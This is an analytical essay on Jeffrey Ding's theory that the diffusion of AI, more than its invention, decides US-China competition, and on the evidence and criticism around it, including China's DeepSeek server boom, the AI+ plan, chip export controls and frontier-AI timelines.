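The boom was brief. After April, enquiries to sellers fell from hundreds a day to little more than ten. Erica Zhao, a reporter for the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, asked vendors about repeat orders and found only one, for two more machines at a research institute. Vendors had often announced that an application was ready before they had adapted it. The machines could not always serve enough people at once at large hospitals, and small hospitals' computer systems were too old to connect to them. Many early buyers mainly wanted to be able to say they had adopted DeepSeek.

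In early 2026 Ding returned to the subject in ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review*, which covers Leiphone's account of the year. Leiphone described the machines as "things of the past" that had lasted four months. Some ran only smaller, weaker versions of DeepSeek, and their software was difficult to update without new hardware. Many companies asked about buying one but gave up when they realised they lacked the technical staff to maintain it. This last detail best supports Ding's thesis, since it points to a shortage of skills.

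The evidence is thin, however. Both issues of the newsletter rely on one trade publication, whose reporters talked mainly to people who sell the machines and who don't always know what customers did after they stopped ordering. A hospital disappointed with its server may have dropped AI or started renting a better model through the cloud. Overall use was growing very quickly in the same months. According to CNNIC, China's daily consumption of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, passed 30 trillion by June 2025, more than 300 times the level eighteen months before. The episode shows that the early announcements were a poor guide to real use, but not that Chinese organisations stopped adopting AI.

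Seow has raised the question of who decides what counts as uptake, and the answers differed for the DeepSeek machines. A purchase was enough for a city government trying to please Beijing. Leiphone's vendors looked for a second order, and Ding wants to see AI in everyday use across many kinds of work. The question applies equally to the United States, where the Census Bureau's measure of AI use nearly doubled after it reworded one survey question.

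Ding's view has changed little over these years. In 2023 he described China's capacity for diffusion as "lethargic", his essay found a "sizable implementation gap", and in 2025 he called the adoption of DeepSeek shallow, narrow and slow. His evidence, however, shifted from international rankings to reports about particular products and buyers. These reports show more directly what firms do, but one failed product can't establish a national average, which a ranking at least tries to measure.

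### The argument that China is ahead

Several writers agree with Ding that spreading AI matters more than inventing it, and conclude that this favours China. In *China is betting on spreading AI*, Choyleva (2026) argues that China can pursue the most advanced AI while deploying it widely, and that for the rest of Asia this may count for more than who has the smartest new model. The argument rests on government policy, manufacturing and cheap open models.

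China's State Council published the "AI+" plan in August 2025. It calls for AI throughout science, industry, consumption, public services and government, and for the "penetration rate" of AI devices, agents and applications to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Sheehan asked several people, some with a background in Chinese law or policy, what these percentages refer to. They gave different answers, and most said the text is unclear. He considers the targets close to impossible to reach and impossible to measure.

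Sheehan still thinks the plan matters. Chinese plans of this kind work through what he calls "call and response", in which the leadership announces a priority and officials, investors and universities compete to act on it because doing so brings promotions and subsidies. Much of the spending is wasteful, but Sheehan, who closely followed the "Internet+" campaign of 2015 and the AI plan of 2017, believes that both sped up progress. The new plan also makes it safer for officials to experiment, and may encourage courts to let AI companies train on copyrighted work.

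His doubts are about funding and the difficulty of adoption. Local governments have less to spend since the property market collapsed, and private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. It is also much harder to build AI into a factory's operations than it was to put a restaurant on a payment app. His point about investment has weakened since he wrote. He expected investment in 2025 to end at about the 2024 level, but CNNIC counted an increase of two-thirds, to 153 billion yuan, or roughly $21 billion.

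Sheehan tentatively expects the plan to disappoint, but he rejects Ding's account of the past. He thinks China has used the spread of technology very successfully over the past twenty years to move into more advanced industries. If he is right, China's present difficulties come from a weak economy, and a recovery could remove them. Ding attributes them to a shortage of skills and poor links between universities and firms, which would take much longer to fix.

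Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire of Harvard make the fullest case for China in a working paper of April 2026, which Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global* summarises. They call China's strategy "diffusion-forward". American companies, in a service economy with plentiful private capital, mostly build AI to help with office work, while China wants to use it in the production of physical goods, where it already has scale. The state invests through more than 2,000 government funds, and local governments turn national goals into local ones. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen adds that diffusion needs large manufacturers willing to try new machines and a home market big enough to support the companies that make them, none of which comes from having the best language model.

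This challenges Ding's theory because it starts from capital and customers, which the theory ranks below skills. If a government can pay for the first thousand installations and find a carmaker to host them, firms may develop through practice the skills they could not have hired.

Cheap open models strengthen the argument. A firm can run and modify an open model without paying its developer, and according to China Innovation Watch, DeepSeek's V3.2 costs about a twenty-fifth as much to run as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Low prices matter most to small businesses, where Ding thought China was weakest. Yicai Global reported in *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026) that the top six models on one global usage ranking in September 2026 were all Chinese, but that ranking includes users outside China. The companies that gave up on DeepSeek machines also had a free model, but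 they lacked people who could make it work.

UBTECH, a Shenzhen maker of humanoid robots, is the main example of AI in Chinese factories. The city of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan in the company to bring it into the local car industry's supply chain. UBTECH's plant there reportedly built its first Walker S2 robot in June 2025 and its thousandth that December. Few other countries could scale up production of a new machine so fast. Chinese carmakers and the battery company CATL have also signed contracts with humanoid robot makers.

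Building robots quickly is not the same as using AI widely, though. Robotics received 38 percent of Chinese AI investment in 2025, and a state that concentrates money in one promising new industry is following a strategy close to the one leading-sector theory implies. The robots will be evidence of diffusion in Ding's sense once they do useful work in many industries. Chen says that UBTECH's robots still need much improvement. Humanoid hands are clumsy, and a robot on a production line has to judge distances and anticipate moving objects, which models trained on text do badly. He talks of solving these problems over five to ten years.

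## Ding's policy advice and the objections to it

Ding gave Congress much the same advice in his testimony to the commission on China in February 2023 and to the Senate Intelligence Committee that September. He asked legislators to stay calm about China, revive an advisory office that Congress had closed, and pay for spreading technology as well as inventing it.

The call for calm follows from the diffusion deficit. If the usual measures overrate China, they also overstate the need for an emergency response. Ding warned the commission that even popular interventions in technology policy can backfire, so leaving things alone is sometimes defensible. He also pointed out that its 2022 report to Congress used the word "innovation" 146 times and "diffusion" twice. In his 2023 Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, he added that American rules on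 AI would not let China race ahead. He relied partly on an estimate he had made with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao that Chinese language models were years behind their foreign rivals. That estimate no longer held by January 2025, when DeepSeek came close to the best American models. This weakens his reassurance about regulation but not his claims about diffusion, which don't depend on the size of that gap.

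Ding wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress from 1972 to 1995, to give legislators a more balanced picture of where the United States and China stand. Reviving it would not strengthen any step in his causal chain from engineers to national productivity. A new office would also face the same shortage of good adoption data that weakens Ding's own rankings, so it would be most useful if it collected data itself.

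His spending proposals fit the theory more closely. More support for community colleges, the two-year colleges that train many American technicians, would widen the pool of people able to apply AI, which is the first step in the chain. Applied technology centres, which test products and do practical research for industry, would strengthen ties between universities and firms. Field services, which send specialists to small businesses, would directly help industries with few engineers of their own adopt AI.

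In *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Ding named existing programmes that could do this work. He asked the government to fully implement the training provisions of the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. For field services, he pointed to the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a national network of advisers to smaller manufacturers. He thinks research spending also helps adoption indirectly and does not oppose it, but he complains that it has become the "boilerplate recommendation" for every strategic technology.

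Some evidence supports Ding's choice of measures. The OECD's *The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence* lists limited access to AI skills among the main reasons firms fail to apply AI. It also mentions poor data and managers who underestimate how much of the business they will have to change. Advisers can help by narrowing a vague ambition to one problem and building a small trial. Ding's theory ranks managers' reluctance to reorganise below skills as a factor, so field services may be better policy than the theory alone would suggest.

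About 100 experts at the workshop behind SeedAI's *AI Ready America Workshop Report* concluded that the United States already had suitable networks for these services, including agricultural extension offices, small business centres and community colleges. They said these lacked staff, training and steady funding. NIST, the standards agency that runs the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, says the partnership's centres already assess whether manufacturers are ready for AI and help them plan how to introduce it. Its evidence is a set of success stories, such as that of a Georgia manufacturer that improved its efficiency and quality. These show that the service can work, but not how much faster AI would spread if Congress doubled the partnership's budget.

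### The marathon and the sprint

Ding made the best-known version of this argument in *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), a paper for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. He argues that the United States is preparing for the wrong race and proposes a national strategy for spreading AI. He says national security officials imagine an *innovation sprint*, which one country will win within a few years by building artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most intellectual work. Ding instead expects a *diffusion marathon*, in which countries compete for decades to put AI to use throughout their economies.

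He explained the difference in a January 2026 interview for the *South China Morning Post*'s Open Questions series. Believers in the sprint think the winner will gain a permanent technological lead and a decisive military advantage. In the marathon, which has no obvious finish line, success depends on whether a country can get breakthroughs out of its leading laboratories and into small businesses in places like Qinghai, an inland Chinese province, or Iowa, where Ding grew up.

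CNAS (2025), a Washington security policy think tank, had reached a similar conclusion that July, urging the United States to behave like a "strategic marathoner". Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races between the United States and China, including separate ones to invent AI, to bring it into national security organisations and to bring it into the economy. They think a government has to run the sprint and the marathon at once. Much of Ding's programme allows this, because money for community colleges does not stop a laboratory from training a larger model, but the two approaches conflict over policies meant to hold China back.

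In his *Foreign Affairs* essay, Ding complained that American policymakers were preoccupied with stopping inventions from leaking to China, such as by denying visas to Chinese graduate students in advanced fields and restricting exports of the powerful chips used to train large models. He argued that no country had managed to monopolise the foundational technologies of earlier industrial revolutions, so the United States wouldn't be able to cut China off from AI. In *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, an interview by the Washington think tank CSIS, he recommended "running fast" instead of restricting China's access.

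Ding's theory makes the case against turning foreign students away stronger than the history alone does, because graduates who stay add to the pool of engineers who can apply AI in American firms. If the United States turns such a student away, it loses those skills even if it keeps some knowledge from China. This counts against excluding whole fields of study, though it doesn't settle what to do about an applicant who poses a real espionage risk.

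Chip controls are harder to judge. Ding set out their drawbacks in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), an issue of his ChinAI newsletter. The controls may push China to develop its own advanced chips sooner, and lead suppliers to reorganise in ways that put them out of reach of future controls. They also make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety, particularly if inspectors could one day use features built into chips to verify an agreement. Ding allows that the controls might be worthwhile despite this last drawback, but he wants their supporters to acknowledge it.

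Ding is harsher about the Trump administration. Its AI Action Plan names slow adoption as the main bottleneck, which is close to his diagnosis. But he told the South China Morning Post that the plan was like treating a sprained ankle while the patient was bleeding out, because the administration had done far more to damage the country's ability to spread AI than to help it. His criticism is a forecast about the next few decades, so the rise in American AI use during 2025 and 2026 does not refute it. People can start using chatbots quickly while the country trains or attracts fewer engineers, and the effect on firms would appear only later.

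### Slow rewards and foreign chips

Drezner doubts that politicians will follow Ding's advice. In the roundtable on the book, he objected that the gains from diffusion arrive too late to help the leaders who fund it, and that Ding ignores who wins and loses from it. A president who funds technical training may be long out of office before productivity rises, but can open a new chip factory before the next election.

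Ding replied that the CHIPS and Science Act did include training programmes. This shows that Congress can vote for skills training, but the act is an awkward example for him because its main purpose was to win back a leading sector, semiconductors, and the training came with the factories. In 2024 Ding urged the government to implement the training provisions fully, which suggests that they were easier to pass than to carry out. Supporters of diffusion may therefore do best by attaching their programmes to bills that legislators want for other reasons.

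Ding's other reply was that a theory is useful if governments can learn from it what not to do. That is true, and avoiding a mistake can be cheaper than running a programme. But the policies he wants the United States to stop are politically attractive in a way that training is not. An export ban takes effect at once and looks tough, while its costs are spread over many years.

Neither reply deals with the people who would lose from AI adoption. Workers whose jobs AI threatens and professions that control entry to their field have reasons to slow adoption, and they can organise now, whereas most of the people who would benefit don't yet know it. Ding had already conceded to ChinaTalk that vested interests affect the pace of diffusion. If those interests are strong enough, a country could train plenty of engineers and still find that firms and public services make little use of them.

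Wei and Solingen object instead that the book underrates dependence on foreign countries and their supply chains. Ding's own research on AI shows why this matters. He told the Senate committee that he and Xiao had found 17 Chinese language models trained on chips from the American company Nvidia and only three on Chinese-made chips. Chinese chips were several generations behind the best, and one of the three models, Huawei's PanGu-α, seemed to have used much less computing power than good practice called for.

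This dependence weakens the analogy with earlier industrial revolutions. A country that wanted interchangeable manufacturing could buy a few machine tools, copy them and train its own mechanics. Advanced chips are much harder to copy, and a country needs a continuing supply of them. Language models also run on chips whenever firms use them, so a shortage could slow the spread of AI through Chinese industry as well as the work of Chinese laboratories. Chip controls can therefore also be used to limit a rival's diffusion of AI.

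Ding's warning about the long-term effects of controls is a partial answer. If the controls lead China to build its own chip industry, its dependence is temporary and the United States loses its leverage. If that takes ten years, the chip shortage would be a minor delay in a contest lasting half a century, but it could decide one that ends in 2030.

### Could frontier AI decide the contest?

The most serious challenge to Ding's advice is that the most advanced AI may not behave like electricity. It could speed up research so much that the leading country stays ahead, do the work of adoption itself, or give one country a military advantage before the economic competition has properly begun.

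The AI company Anthropic made a version of this argument in its May 2026 paper *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*. In one scenario, the United States has a commanding lead in 2028. In the other, China is level with it and authoritarian governments set the rules. Anthropic wants tighter enforcement of chip controls to prevent the second scenario. It assumes that a government could put a new military capability "onto the field in weeks, not years".

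Ding rejects both the date and the speed. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and Ding notes that the company has since moved the date to 2028. He has heard since 2017 that such systems were two years away. On speed, he found that more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies took a long time to have their main effects. The missed dates are a good reason to distrust the next one, but they are weaker support for Ding's alternative of ten years or more. A forecast can be two years too early without being ten years too early, and AI has improved enormously since he first heard the two-year forecast.

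AI that speeds up research would not by itself overturn Ding's theory. Faster research gives a country better models, but its firms still have to find uses for them. AI would pose a greater challenge to the theory if agents could do that work too, by studying a company's records, rewriting its software and training its staff.

Ding discusses this possibility briefly, using an experiment in which OpenAI built a software product with no handwritten code. A team of three engineers had to change its way of working. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor-quality AI output, and their main job became designing the environment the agents worked in and giving them feedback. Ding asks readers to imagine making such changes across a whole economy or army.

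The example shows that skilled people were still necessary, which supports Ding's emphasis on engineers. It gives less support to his view that diffusion is slow. The Friday clean-ups lasted only "for a time", so the team adapted far faster than factory owners rearranged their buildings around electric motors. Later teams can also copy what it learned. If AI comes to drive its own diffusion, as Wei and Solingen suggest it might, Ding loses his main reason for expecting an American advantage, even if he is right that diffusion decides the contest.

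On military power, Ding draws on research into how electricity changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. He also thinks Anthropic's claim about a timescale of weeks relies too heavily on drone development in Ukraine, where he considers AI's role exaggerated. The two timescales may describe different things, since an army that already has thousands of drones could load better software onto them quickly, but acquiring the drones and learning to fight with them takes much longer.

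Cyberattacks need even less diffusion, since one intelligence agency with one good model could carry them out. In its paper, Anthropic illustrates this danger with Mythos, one of its own models. It argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built Mythos, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to a system that could find and break into critical American infrastructure on its own. Ding thinks this argument has some validity, because Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might oblige laboratories to share such abilities with the government first. He adds that the rules are vague about whom they cover and which flaws count.

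Ding also doubts that AI helps attackers more than defenders. He cites the software maker Mozilla, which used Mythos to look for flaws and found that many of its systems were already fairly well protected. But defence also depends on diffusion. Mozilla has expert security staff, while a small hospital or water company may take months to install a fix. During that delay, the country with the best model could have a real advantage over a rival that spreads technology well but not instantly.

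Ding leaves military power out of his theory, although he notes that being first to field a weapon is different from equipping a whole force with it. The theory therefore doesn't fully support his advice on export controls, which are partly a military policy. Even if the controls do little for long-run productivity, that alone doesn't show that the United States should drop them.

The two sides disagree mainly about how long a new AI capability takes to affect national power. If it takes a decade or more, as Ding believes, China has time to replace the chips it cannot buy, and the United States has time to benefit from training more engineers. If it takes a year or two, a temporary lead in chips could be decisive, and students who enter community college now may graduate too late to affect the outcome.
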